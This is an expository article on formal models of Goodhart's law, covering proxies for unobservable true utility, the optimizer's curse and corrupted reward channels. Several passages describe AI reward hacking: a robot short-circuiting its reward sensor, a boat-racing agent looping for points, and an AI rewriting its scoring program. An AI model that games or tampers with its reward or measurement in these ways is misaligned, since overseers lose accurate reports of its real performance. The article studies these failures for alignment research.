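# Formal models of Goodhart's law when true utility cannot be observed directly

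## Goodhart's law and the parts of a formal model

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people use it as a target. It began as a remark about monetary policy, and writers later applied it to schools, hospitals and universities. More recently, artificial intelligence researchers have tried to express it mathematically, because a learning system can pursue a numerical target much harder than people can.

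A university that wants good research cannot observe a paper's quality directly, but it can count the paper's citations. Quality is the *true utility* in this example, meaning how good an outcome really is by the standard of the people concerned. The citation count is the *proxy*, the quantity they measure and optimise instead. A formal model of Goodhart's law describes how the two are related and predicts how true utility changes as someone increases the proxy.

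### Two wordings and two claims

In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the money supply. Each chose the definition of money that had so far shown the most stable relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the quantities the banks had chosen. This account comes from *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned blog text that reads as the British economist Charles Goodhart's own. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart proposed a general law, half as a joke: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, he complained mildly that he is better known for this throwaway line than for hundreds of serious articles.

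Most people know the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern adapted this wording from a line by Keith Hoskin in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her paper on the auditing of British universities. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* lists publication and citation counts among the indicators she had in view.

Goodhart's sentence is about a regularity that collapses, and Strathern's is about a measure that stops being good. Both amount to an *information claim*, that under optimisation the proxy becomes less informative about true utility. Neither mentions harm, but people also use the law's name for a *harm claim*, that optimising the proxy makes true utility fall. The two claims are easy to confuse. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) introduces its subject as optimisation that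 has become "ineffective or harmful", then defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy, which is only the information claim.

Evidence that a proxy has become less informative need not be evidence that the true outcome has become worse. Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, studied a popular citation score (a scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each). Among highly cited physicists, the rank correlation between h-index and scientific awards fell from 0.34 in 2010 to 0.00 in 2019. The h-index therefore became less informative, at least about awards, but these correlations don't measure whether physics got worse. It also isn't clear that targeting caused the drop. Koltun and Hafner associate it with changing authorship, including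 papers with thousands of authors, though the decline remained when they left out the scientists with the most coauthors.

### What a model has to specify

A model needs a set of options to choose from, such as papers, job candidates or research plans. It also needs true utility, written U, which gives each option a value, and a proxy, written V, which gives each option a score. (Many papers write G for the goal and M for the metric.) The model must then relate U to V. It can use a measurement function, which turns true utility and perhaps other facts into the proxy value, or it can make assumptions about the error, e = V − U. The subtraction requires U and V to be in the same units, which they aren't if U is a paper's quality and V is its citation count.

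The last part is a model of optimisation. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple version, a regulator sets a threshold and permits only the options whose V reaches it. A higher threshold means more optimisation pressure. Other models keep the top fraction α of options and increase the pressure by shrinking α. In models of learning systems, the options are often *policies*, which are rules for choosing actions. For example, "fund the applicant with the most citations" is a policy, and its true utility is how well things go, on average, when someone follows it.

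"On average" has a technical meaning there. The *expectation* of U, written E[U], is its average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A *conditional expectation* is the same kind of average over only some of the outcomes. For example, E[U | V = 50] is the average quality of papers with exactly 50 citations, and E[U | V ≥ 50] is the average quality of papers with 50 or more. *Correlation* is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line trend. A correlation of 1 means they fall exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no straight-line trend. A rank correlation compares only the orderings of the two quantities.

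The UK's Research Excellence Framework has panels of experts grade research from one star to four. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) compared those grades with citation counts, adjusted for field and year, for 87,739 journal articles. The rank correlation was positive in all 34 fields but ranged from 0.02 to 0.57, with the highest value in chemistry. Every field had at least one article among its 25 most cited that did not have four stars.

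Take an invented field near the upper end of that range, where V and U have a correlation of 0.5. Let U and e both follow the normal distribution (the bell curve) and be independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the other. Measure U from its average, in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. Selecting papers by V then gives:

| Papers kept | Average U of those kept | Correlation of U and V among those kept |
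|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.50 |
| Top 10% by V | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| Top 1% by V | 1.33 | 0.18 |
| Top 0.1% by V | 1.68 | 0.15 |

The information claim holds here, but the harm claim fails. Among the most cited papers, citation counts are little help in identifying the best, but stricter selection still raises average quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this pattern *benign*. As selection becomes stricter, the correlation between the proxy and true utility goes to zero while expected true utility goes to its maximum.

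The related terms "weak" and "strong" are less settled. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when over-optimising is useless for true utility and strong when it is harmful. For Majka and El-Mhamdi, the law is weak when expected U stays below some bound lower than its maximum and strong when expected U falls to its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) defines the terms by the correlation among the selected options, which shrinks to zero in the weak case, where optimisation "becomes useless", and turns negative in the strong case. This last definition needs caution, because the correlation in the table also shrinks to zero even though the optimisation is far from useless. Which outcome occurs depends largely on whether the error has heavy tails, meaning how often it takes extreme values.

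### Ways in which true utility can be unobserved

U can be unobservable for several reasons. The mildest is that observing it takes too much work. Someone could judge the quality of a paper by reading it carefully, but the UK exercise gave each assessor about 370 outputs to score in roughly a year, and those were only a selection of one country's research. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) adds a problem of timing. Journal editors would like to know whether a study will replicate before they accept it, but that information does not exist until after they have to decide.

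Sometimes nobody has written U down. A hiring committee may recognise good research when it sees it and still have no definition of it. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, points out that the goal behind a metric can be unknown, incoherent or in conflict with another goal, and gives a committee of people with different values as a simple example. If their aims conflict badly enough, there may be no single U for a proxy to track.

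U may also be definite, but the decision-maker can learn about it only through reports. For this reason, Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* separates three things: what we do, the target we want to affect, and the measurement we use to read the target. For example, a dean may know the quality of a laboratory's work only from referees' letters. The dean can collect more letters but can never compare them with the quality itself.

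The last problem is that U may only rank research, without meaningful distances between the ranks. Four stars are better than three, but Thelwall and colleagues doubt that the gap between one star and two equals the gap between three and four, or that the size of such a gap means anything. If it doesn't, neither "average quality" nor e has a definite meaning. The proxy can hide this problem. Braganza notes that decisions require a ranking on a single scale, and a citation count supplies one whether or not research quality has a scale of its own.

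Models differ in which of these they assume, often implicitly. When Majka and El-Mhamdi give U a normal distribution, they assume that it has a scale and that the analyst knows its overall spread, so only the value of the particular option is hidden. Manheim and Garrabrant assume less about the distribution, but they too give every state a real number as its true utility. The difference affects which remedies are available, because checking a sample of top-scoring options by hand can help an organisation if U is merely laborious to measure, but not if U has no agreed definition.

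### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the ways in which a proxy can fail into four kinds.

- *Regressional*: selecting for a high V also selects for a high e, because both U and e push V up. The most cited paper of the year is probably good, and probably also lucky in its timing or its topic.
- *Extremal*: very high values of V occur in unusual circumstances, where the ordinary relation between V and U no longer holds. Thelwall and colleagues mention the fraudulent study linking the MMR vaccine to autism, which collected a great many citations for bad reasons.
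- *Causal*: someone raises V by a route that does not pass through U. A university that mails its papers to every scholar in a field may get them cited more, and the research is exactly what it was.
- *Adversarial*: other people, with aims of their own, act on V because they know that someone is using it. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, posed as a fictional scientist and bought 50 citations.

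The last of these has become something of an industry. Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Citation Farming on ResearchGate*, collected 2,988 papers that five suspicious accounts had uploaded to ResearchGate, a site where scholars share their work, and found 240 groups of papers with identical reference lists. Such groups supplied 224 of one author's 436 citations, though this does not prove that the author paid for them. Goodhart's own later work also covers this case. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model people who manipulate, at a cost, the data that a prediction formula uses as input.

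The four kinds often occur together, and it is debatable whether all of them count as Goodhart's law. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional kind is not really Goodhart's law. The objection has some merit, because in the invented field above, selection does not change the relation between citations and quality across all papers, and the selector has only looked at one end of it. Manheim and Garrabrant, however, regard the regressional kind as the most fundamental of the four because it affects every inexact proxy.

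### From correlation to choice

Everyday use of a proxy rests on a short argument. V is correlated with U, so an option with a higher V probably has a higher U, so the best choice is the option with the highest V. In symbols, let ρ be the correlation and σ_U and σ_V the standard deviations of the two quantities. The best straight-line guess at U for an option with proxy value v is

E[U] + ρ (σ_U / σ_V) (v − E[V]).

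If ρ is positive, the guess rises with v, and the option with the largest v gets the largest guess.

But a straight line that fits well across all the options can still predict U badly for the option with the highest V. Suppose there are ten papers with V = 1, 2, …, 10. The first nine have U equal to V, and the tenth, a notorious fraud, has U = 0. The correlation between U and V is 0.45, which would be respectable in the British data. Choosing the paper with the highest V selects the fraud, which has the lowest U of the ten.

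The argument holds only under three conditions. The conditional expectation E[U | V = v] must be highest at the top of the available range, whatever the overall trend. The available options must resemble those for which someone measured the correlation, and choosing by V must not change how V relates to U. Purely regressional error, like that in the table, is compatible with all three conditions. Choosing the highest V is then still right, but it would be a mistake to expect U to be as high as V. In that invented field, a paper that scores 8 above the average on V is on average only 2 above it on U, and the other 6 are error. Extremal failures violate the first or second condition, while causal and adversarial failures violate the third. Most of the mathematics of Goodhart's law concerns when these conditions hold and how much a decision-maker who never sees U can know about whether they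 do.

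## True utility as the proxy plus an unknown difference

A decision-maker who never sees U may still know something about it. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, asked how much follows from a very small piece of knowledge, namely that Goodhart's law applies to the proxy at hand. His blog post *All I know is Goodhart* (2019) splits true utility into a part that the agent knows and a part that it does not:

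U = V + W.

W is the error e with its sign reversed. All three are functions that give a number to each *world history*, meaning a complete course that events could take. (One commenter objected that the difference between U and V may not even exist if people can reach U only through measurement.)

### Why uncertainty alone changes nothing

The agent has a probability distribution p over the functions that W could be. Write E(V | π) for the average proxy value when the agent follows policy π, and likewise for U and W. An agent that wants the highest expected true utility rates each policy at

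E(V | π) + Σ p(W) E(W | π),

where the sum runs over all the candidates for W. Armstrong first assumes that p is symmetric, so that for every candidate W the opposite function −W is equally probable. The two contribute E(W | π) and −E(W | π), which cancel. The whole sum is therefore zero for every policy, and the agent picks the policy with the highest E(V | π).

Even if the agent is nearly certain that V is wrong by a lot, it will still maximise V, because it has no idea in which direction V is wrong. The argument doesn't require symmetry. The agent makes the same choice under any p that gives W the same average for every policy, since adding a constant to every rating doesn't change the ranking. The spread of p doesn't matter either, because the agent compares policies only by their averages.

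### Adding the fact that maximising does harm

Armstrong then adds the claim that maximising V makes U fall. His example is a nail factory, where U is the number of true nails and V is the number of straight pieces of metal. Suppose the factory ordinarily makes 100 straight pieces, of which 90 are nails. A powerful agent that maximises V takes over more metal production and makes 1,000 plain rods and no nails. V rises from 100 to 1,000, U falls from 90 to 0, and W falls from −10 to −1,000.

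Under a symmetric p, the agent must consider the opposite difference, −W, equally likely. True utility would then be V − W = 2V − U, or twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails. With the invented numbers, this quantity rises from 110 to 2,000 as the agent maximises V, so anyone with this true utility would welcome the rods. But hardly anyone wants pieces of metal and dislikes nails. Armstrong argues that people who worry about Goodhart's law already believe that true utility resembles U rather than V − W, and this belief breaks the symmetry.

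To write the belief down, let π₀ be a default policy, such as running the factory as before, and let π_V be the policy that maximises V. The harm claim is that

E(U | π₀) > E(U | π_V).

Replacing U by V + W on both sides and collecting the W terms gives

E(W | π₀) − E(W | π_V) > C, where C = E(V | π_V) − E(V | π₀).

C is how much the proxy V rises when we maximise it, and it can't be negative, because no policy has a higher V than π_V. The inequality holds only if W falls by more than V rises. In the factory example, W falls by 990 and V rises by 900.

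The left-hand side, written L(W), is linear in W, so doubling W doubles L(W), and adding two candidates adds their values of L. With only three possible world histories, each W would be a point in three-dimensional space, and the points where L(W) = C would form a plane. With more histories, they form a hyperplane, the equivalent flat boundary in a higher dimension. This boundary separates the candidates that are compatible with the harm claim from those that are not. A commenter objected that the boundary divides the expected values of W, not the functions themselves. Armstrong replied that expectation is affine with respect to utility functions, so a flat boundary in the expected values is also a flat boundary in the space of functions.

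The surviving side never holds more than half of the original probability. If W survives, L(W) is above C, so L(−W) is below −C and −W fails. When C is positive, −W can fail without W surviving, because both fail if L(W) lies between −C and C.

The agent now averages over only the candidates W that satisfy the inequality. Their average, W′, is Σ p(W) W over these candidates, divided by their total probability, and the agent maximises V + W′. Because L is linear and each of these candidates satisfies the inequality, W′ satisfies it too. So V + W′ ranks the default policy above π_V for any p that gives the harm claim a nonzero probability. The ranking of the other policies depends on p.

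### A case with three policies

Suppose the agent can choose a default, a moderate or an extreme policy, with V equal to 0, 6 and 10 respectively. W is 0 on the default and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 on each of the other two. Before learning anything about harm, the agent picks the extreme policy because its expected U is 10, the highest of the three.

The agent then learns that the extreme policy is worse than the default. The inequality becomes 0 − W > 10, so W on the extreme policy must be below −10, one standard deviation below its mean. The agent had given this a probability of about 16%. A normal variable restricted to that lower tail averages about 1.525 standard deviations below the mean, so W′ on the extreme policy is about −15.25.

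The agent's assessment of the moderate policy should now depend on the correlation ρ between W on that policy and W on the extreme policy. W′ on the moderate policy is −15.25ρ.

| Policy | V | V + W′ if W is independent across policies | V + W′ if the correlation is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 6 | 6 | −6.2 |
| Extreme | 10 | −5.25 | −5.25 |

With independence, the agent picks the moderate policy. With a correlation of 0.8, W′ for the moderate policy is about −12.2, so the agent picks the default. It switches at a correlation of about 0.39.

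Armstrong notes that the restriction is tightest for the most powerful agents, since they raise V the most and so have the largest C. The example is consistent with this, since W′ under the extreme policy would be about −23.7 if that policy reached V = 20 with the same spread of W.

### How far one fact goes

One commenter on the post argued that the restriction will do little unless W has some known structure. If W could be any function, its value on the V-maximising policy carries almost no information about its value elsewhere, and the agent will find a very different policy that also scores very high on V. We can see this in the three-policy case by adding a fourth policy with V = 9.9 and an independent W, again with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The agent rates this policy at 9.9 and chooses it, although it has no more reason to trust V there than it originally had on the extreme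 policy. Learning about harm has lowered the proxy value of the agent's choice by 0.1 without making the agent more cautious.

Armstrong more or less accepted this, replying, "You can't get too much work from a single bit of information". As a fix, the commenter suggested assuming that every policy that does too well on V is worse than the default. Each such assumption cuts the space with another plane. But the commenter suspected that this might just be a complicated way of specifying a satisficer, an agent that stops once V is good enough. The fix also requires someone to decide how well is "too well".

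The objection seems right for a very broad p, but it matters less when high-scoring policies score high for the same reason. A factory that floods the world with long rods and one that floods it with short rods probably have very similar values of W. But the agent needs to know that these values are similar, and the harm claim does not include that information.

A second commenter asked where p would come from. An agent that knows only the proxy would seem to need knowledge of true utility that the proxy leaves out before it could estimate how the two differ. If programmers instead wrote V + W′ into the agent, they would have to compute W′ and recompute it whenever the agent became more capable. In the example, a modest change to p reverses the decision. If the correlation stays at 0.8 but W on the moderate policy has a standard deviation of 3, perhaps because that policy stays closer to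 ordinary behaviour, then W′ for that policy is only about −3.7 and the agent prefers it to the default.

Armstrong replied briefly that harm from maximising a proxy is typical of the things humans care about, though not of utility functions in general, and added, "That's the extra info we have." He had given a longer answer some months earlier in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019), which imagines a robot that must cross a grid to reach a flag. The robot loses 1 point for each turn and 100 for running over a baby, so it avoids the baby but smashes the vases, which nobody thought to include in the scoring. Armstrong proposes telling the robot instead that people value about one in six of the objects lying around, each at a tenth of the value of a baby. The robot then takes a longer path that crosses two unknown objects, with an expected score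 of −9 − 10 × (2/6), or about −12.3.

People may also get the one-in-six figure wrong. In his second version, they actually value one object in three. They first estimate one in twelve, raise it to one in nine after some breakages and then to one in six, and stay there. The robot notices that every correction raises the estimate, moves to one in three on its own, and risks only a single object.

This shows how an agent could learn part of p from people's behaviour, but the robot learns only the value of one parameter that its model already includes. Wei Dai asked in the comments how the AI would find an error to which its model assigned no probability, such as a kind of computation that is terrible but that everyone had marked as worth exactly zero. Armstrong replied that this last part of the proposal was "more aspirational" and underdeveloped.

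Other commenters on the 2019 post raised the matter of when to stop. Knowing that V eventually does harm doesn't tell an agent how far it can safely go, and one of them used a small example of two goods that draw on the same resources to show that the stopping point depends on facts the agent may not have. This problem remains even if W is perfectly correlated across policies. Replace the three policies with a continuous range, one for each proxy value v from 0 to 10, and let W on each of them be Z × (v/10)^k, where Z is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The agent again learns that v = 10 is worse than the default, so the average of Z among the survivors is −15.25, and the agent maximises

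v − 15.25 × (v/10)^k.

If k = 1, the difference grows in step with the proxy and the agent should not start. If k = 2, the agent should stop at about v = 3.3, and if k = 3, at about v = 4.7. The three cases share the same fact about harm and differ only in the assumed shape of W.

Armstrong had already conceded in the 2019 post that one fact is not enough to arrive at a good U, though he added in the comments that knowing a measure can fail in extreme circumstances is still "much better than nothing". He later raised the stopping problem himself, as an objection to agents designed to optimise only partially. One such agent, the *quantilizer*, picks at random from the top fraction of policies by proxy value. In *“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?* (2020), he argues that there is no principled way to set the fraction. True utility may collapse in one possible world if the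 fraction falls below a certain level, while in another the agent does well only below that level, so an agent that cannot tell which world it is in has no single safe setting.

### The optimizer's curse

One commenter connected the model with a result from decision analysis, and Armstrong agreed that there is a link. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate V is unbiased, meaning that if an option with true utility U were estimated many times, V would average U. Even so, the chosen option's true utility is lower on average than its estimate.

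Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives the proof in one line. Let a be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

V_a − U_a ≥ V_a − U_b ≥ V_b − U_b.

The first step holds because U_b is at least U_a, and the second because V_a is at least V_b. The truly best option does not depend on the estimates, so the last term averages zero. The first term, the error on the chosen option, must therefore average zero or more, which is the regressional Goodhart effect.

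With three equally good options and independent normal errors of standard deviation 1, the average disappointment is 0.85, and with ten options it is 1.54. It shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart, though more slowly than the original paper reported. For true values of −1, 0 and 1, the paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected to 0.54. Positive correlation between the errors also reduces the disappointment, because an error shared by all the options doesn't change which one ranks highest.

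Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction. The decision-maker starts with a prior distribution for the true values and a model of how estimates scatter around them, then ranks the options by the expected U given the estimates. Suppose that the options are independent, that the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and that the error on an option is normal with standard deviation σ. Its corrected value is

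m + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (V − m).

If σ is the same for every option, all the estimates shrink towards m by the same factor and the same option stays highest, as in the invented citation example. The choice can change when some estimates are less reliable than others. With m = 0 and τ = 10, an estimate of 6 whose error has standard deviation 3 shrinks to 5.5, while an estimate of 10 whose error has standard deviation 10 shrinks to 5.0, so the option with the lower original estimate now ranks higher.

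The correction and Armstrong's restriction serve different purposes because the two models start from different assumptions. Smith and Winkler assume that errors average zero *given U*. In a passage that a commenter on the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* points to, they explain that this isn't enough because the decision-maker knows V but not U when choosing. Armstrong's symmetric p makes the difference average zero *given V*, so the expected U of each policy already equals its V and needs no correction. An agent that maximises V in his first model is not disappointed on average.

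The harm claim can also make the extreme option look worse than a default worth 0, which the correction in this simple form cannot do. Shrinking an estimate of 10 towards a prior mean of 0 leaves it above 0, whereas Armstrong's added fact lowers it to −5.25.

Both methods need someone to supply probabilities. Ben-Haim asks of the Bayesian correction, "Where do you get these pdf's?" (probability density functions), and Armstrong's commenter asked much the same about p. Ben-Haim's alternative needs no probabilities. The decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable U and picks the option that would still meet it under the largest error, measured in units of that option's typical error. With the two estimates above, a minimum of 2 favours the moderate option, which tolerates 1.33 units of error against 0.8 for the extreme option. A minimum of 5 favours the extreme option, which tolerates 0.5 units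 against 0.33 for the moderate one. The choice therefore depends on where the decision-maker sets the minimum.

### Averaging over utilities or guarding against the worst

Armstrong's later posts mostly defend the Bayesian approach, in which an agent averages over all the utilities that might be the true one. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot that can stand on a left or a right square. The robot gives 50.1% probability to a utility that rewards turns spent on the left and 49.9% to one that rewards turns spent on the right. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever. Before knowing which utility would be more probable, a supporter of either would have endorsed staying on the more probable side, because a robot that alternates wastes turns moving between the squares. The policy still looks like a Goodhart failure, since a tiny difference in probability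 makes the second utility irrelevant.

Armstrong argues that if the result still seems wrong, it is because people know things about their values that the example leaves out, just as they know that V − W is an odd thing to want in a nail factory. If each further turn on a square is worth slightly less than the one before, and the future is discounted somewhat, the best policy keeps returning to both squares forever. Armstrong concludes that we need not unduly fear Goodhart effects if the agent averages over utilities instead of backing the most probable one, if the true utility is among the candidates and its probability is not unfairly penalised, if the candidates are on comparable scales, and if the agent's model includes any diminishing returns. He thinks the condition about the true utility is the hardest to ensure. Rohin Shah pointed out, and Armstrong agreed, that the robot can't learn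 more about the true utility in this setting, and that where learning is possible, maximising the current average is almost always worse.

The AI researcher Abram Demski had already criticised this part of the approach. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), he asks why averaging many somewhat wrong proxies should give anything other than another somewhat wrong proxy. V + W′ is an example, since the agent maximises this single function as hard as it once maximised V. Demski argues that Bayesian guarantees usually need *realizability*, the assumption that at least one of the candidates is exactly right. Even then, if the true utility has less than half of the total weight, the agent could drive it to its minimum when doing so raises enough of the other candidates. Armstrong fully accepted the need for realizability, but answered that this second danger exists only if true utility is roughly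 linear in resources. If it drops steeply when some key variable runs short, the average drops too, and the agent has a reason to protect that variable.

A conservative agent would instead judge each policy by how badly it might turn out. In the three-policy case, for example, it could rate each policy by the level of U that the policy has a 95% chance of exceeding. If W is independent across policies, the moderate policy scores about −10.4, so the agent stays with the default. It avoids a 27% chance of ending up below the default but gives up 6 units of expected utility.

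In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong argues that such caution can sacrifice a great deal of value. He compares an agent that maximises the average of the candidate utilities with one that maximises their minimum. Suppose exactly one of a trillion trillion variables is essential, and nobody knows which. The second agent must treat all of them as essential. If one variable has already failed, the agent will give up almost any amount of ordinary value for a minute chance of restoring that variable.

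He argues more generally that anyone who favours the minimum must have a reason to expect it to work better, and can account for that reason when computing the average. His earlier post *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018) gives the example of an agent that divides a budget among 1,005 variables, knowing that people care about five known ones and 100 unidentified others. If the agent maximises only the five, it ignores the rest. If utility is instead the lowest value among the 105 that matter, maximising expected utility leads the agent to spread the budget widely.

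Armstrong calls this argument "not fully proven" and allows that people may be so bad at writing down their own uncertainty that the minimum is safer in practice. He also says the argument does not apply when an agent's target depends only on world GDP and human survival, because no function of those two quantities will make the agent take happiness into account. The half-space result has the same limit, because learning that V does harm can only shift probability among the candidates for W that p already contains.

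## What a measurement function does between utility and proxy

Armstrong's model starts by subtracting V from U. Gordon Worley, one of the commenters on *All I know is Goodhart*, found this strange, because people can know U only through a measurement. He would instead write

V = μ(U),

where μ (the Greek letter mu) is the measurement function. V is then correlated with U but different from it, and there may be no way to compare the two.

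Worley's example is his own sense of beauty. Nobody can observe it directly, but a program could infer from his choices a "beauty function" that predicts how beautiful he would find a painting. People could test the program by comparing its predictions with his ratings of some paintings. They could test only a finite number of paintings, though, and each rating would itself be a measurement, since it is only Worley's report of his sense of beauty. If he overrates his friends' paintings whenever someone asks him, a program that predicts the same inflated ratings will pass the test. Worley thought this was much of the reason Goodhart's law is so robust.

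David Manheim, who co-wrote the four-way classification of Goodhart effects, replied that the objection involves several mechanisms. He took Armstrong's model to be about the regressional effect, which arises whether or not anyone knows U. The gap between a sense of beauty and a report of it is at least partly causal, because repeated questions can change Worley's answers through psychological biases. It could also become adversarial if the AI chose the questions and exploited those biases. If the AI instead learned from a fixed set of past answers, it would have to infer a continuous and perhaps unbounded function from a finite sample. Manheim considered this a general difficulty of learning and only partly a Goodhart problem. Asking Worley more questions would reduce the sampling problem but could make the causal one worse.

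Armstrong replied only that it still helps to know that a measure can fail in extreme circumstances. Neither he nor Manheim examined the formula itself, which is too simple to produce Goodhart's law.

### What the formula leaves out

If V depends only on U, through a strictly increasing function μ, then V ranks the options exactly as U does. The option with the highest V is also the one with the highest U, however strong the optimisation pressure. Choosing by V therefore does no harm, even if the error e is large and nobody can observe U to calculate it. If V = U³, for example, an option with U = 10 has V = 1,000 and e = 990.

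(Gambles are an exception. With V = U², an even chance of U = 0 or U = 10 scores 50 on average, while a certain U of 6 scores only 36. This is a problem about the scale of U.)

Worley's conclusion therefore needs a further assumption about how μ goes wrong. μ may be *saturating* or *coarse*, meaning that it gives the same V to options with different U. Fronsdal's *A Model of Goodhart's Law* mentions a camera that can record brightness only up to a maximum. Past that point, any increase in the reading comes from small random fluctuations. A rating of one to four stars is similarly coarse.

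A μ can also be *noisy*, with V = μ(U, ε), where ε is a random disturbance. It can respond to *irrelevant features*, with V = μ(U, x), where x has no effect on U and might be the size of the canvas. The optimised policy may also be able to *alter* μ, in which case each policy π has its own measurement function and V = μ_π(U). Of these kinds of μ, only a saturating or coarse one is a function of U alone, as in Worley's formula.

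Suppose that an AI picks one of five paintings for Worley by its score V, and that the paintings have the true utilities below.

| Painting | U | V = U² | V capped at 6 | Noisy V | V rises with canvas size | V after the AI acts, if it can alter μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| B | 4 | 16 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 36 | 6 | 6 | 13 | 6 |
| D | 8 | 64 | 6 | 11 | 9 | 8 |
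| E | 10 | 100 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| AI's choice | | E | C, D or E | D | C | A |

Squaring U changes every score, but the AI still chooses the same painting. The cap makes three paintings tie, so an AI that breaks the tie at random gets an average U of 8. The noisy scores contain errors of +1, −1, 0, +3 and −3, and painting D wins because its error is +3. How much U is lost to such errors depends on how often the noise takes extreme values. Averaging over many rounds of scoring would help, because the errors would differ each time. It wouldn't correct for canvas size, because painting C is just as large in every round.

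In the last column, the AI can choose painting A, the worst of the five, and also rewrite the scoring program to give it a 12 instead of a 2. An AI that judged all five paintings by the original program would choose E, but one that predicts the score it will eventually receive would choose A.

One could also describe this case with a fixed μ by adding the state of the scoring program as an input. Mateusz makes a similar point about causal diagrams. An intervention cannot break a correct diagram, and only seems to when the diagram leaves out something that a relationship depends on. The distinction still matters, because someone who checks a proxy in advance can find a bias towards large canvases but not a change to the program that hasn't happened yet. Fronsdal also separates tampering by the agent from outside changes in the environment that alter the relation between goal and proxy.

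### A corrupted reward channel

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied what happens when the reward that the agent sees may be wrong. Their agent moves among a finite number of states. Each state s has a true reward U(s) between 0 and 1, but the agent sees

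V(s) = C_s(U(s)).

The *corruption function* C_s is a measurement function that can differ from state to state. In most states it might return the true reward unchanged. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so C_shower turns every true reward into 1. In a real case from a boat-racing game, an agent got a high score by circling a small lagoon and hitting the same targets, but it lost every race.

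Everitt and colleagues measure failure by *regret*, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than a policy chosen from the start with knowledge of the true rewards. They prove that if U and C can be any functions, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

To prove this, they pair each possible world with a mirror world, in which the true reward of each state is 1 − U(s) and the corruption function is C_s(1 − x) instead of C_s(x). The two reversals cancel:

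C_s(1 − (1 − U(s))) = C_s(U(s)).

The agent therefore sees the same rewards in both worlds and behaves the same way. If it collects a true reward of G over t steps in the first world, it collects t − G in the mirror world. Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy could collect in the first world. The best policy in the mirror world collects t − m, so the agent's regret is M − G in the first world and G − m in the mirror world. These add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more.

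The argument holds for any length of time, so more experience of the same kind can't help. The robot may learn that the shower gives a reading of 1 and baking cakes gives a lower one, but either reading could be corrupt. The mirror world has a similar role to −W in Armstrong's symmetric case. Everitt and colleagues did not find the result surprising, because a model that allows every corruption function leaves no connection between V and U. They took it as a reason to state precisely how V and U are related.

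They next assumed that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. Even then, for some sets of worlds with n possibly corrupt states, an agent that maximises V ends up losing 1 − 1/n of a point per step, or 0.99 when n is 100. A Bayesian agent that treats V only as evidence about U can do just as badly. After exploring every state, it settles on the one with the highest expected U, but the set also contains a world with the same readings in which that state is the worst and another is the best. Only two states need to be corrupt for this to happen.

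This result concerns the worst case, in which an agent is in the bad world and never finds out. An agent that gives the bad world a very small probability may still do well on average, which is the standard Armstrong defends.

### Readings from more than one place

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it cannot check an inflated reading against readings taken from other states. Everitt and colleagues therefore considered *decoupled* feedback, in which an agent in one state can receive a reading about another.

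Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them is corrupt. An ordinary agent reads 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, so the true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1. With decoupled feedback, the agent gets readings about both states from each state. If it reads 0 for the first state and 1 for the second in both states, those must be the true rewards, because any other values would require both states to be corrupt.

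More generally, suppose readings taken in at most q states are corrupt. The agent can learn every state's true reward if it gets a reading about each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, a majority vote gives the right answer because at most q votes are wrong. In both cases, the agent's average regret per step goes to zero. Everitt and colleagues think careful human evaluations, given while the agent is in the laboratory, could realistically meet this condition. So could stories that convey human values, since an agent might come across them in many states. Watching an expert act is a borderline case.

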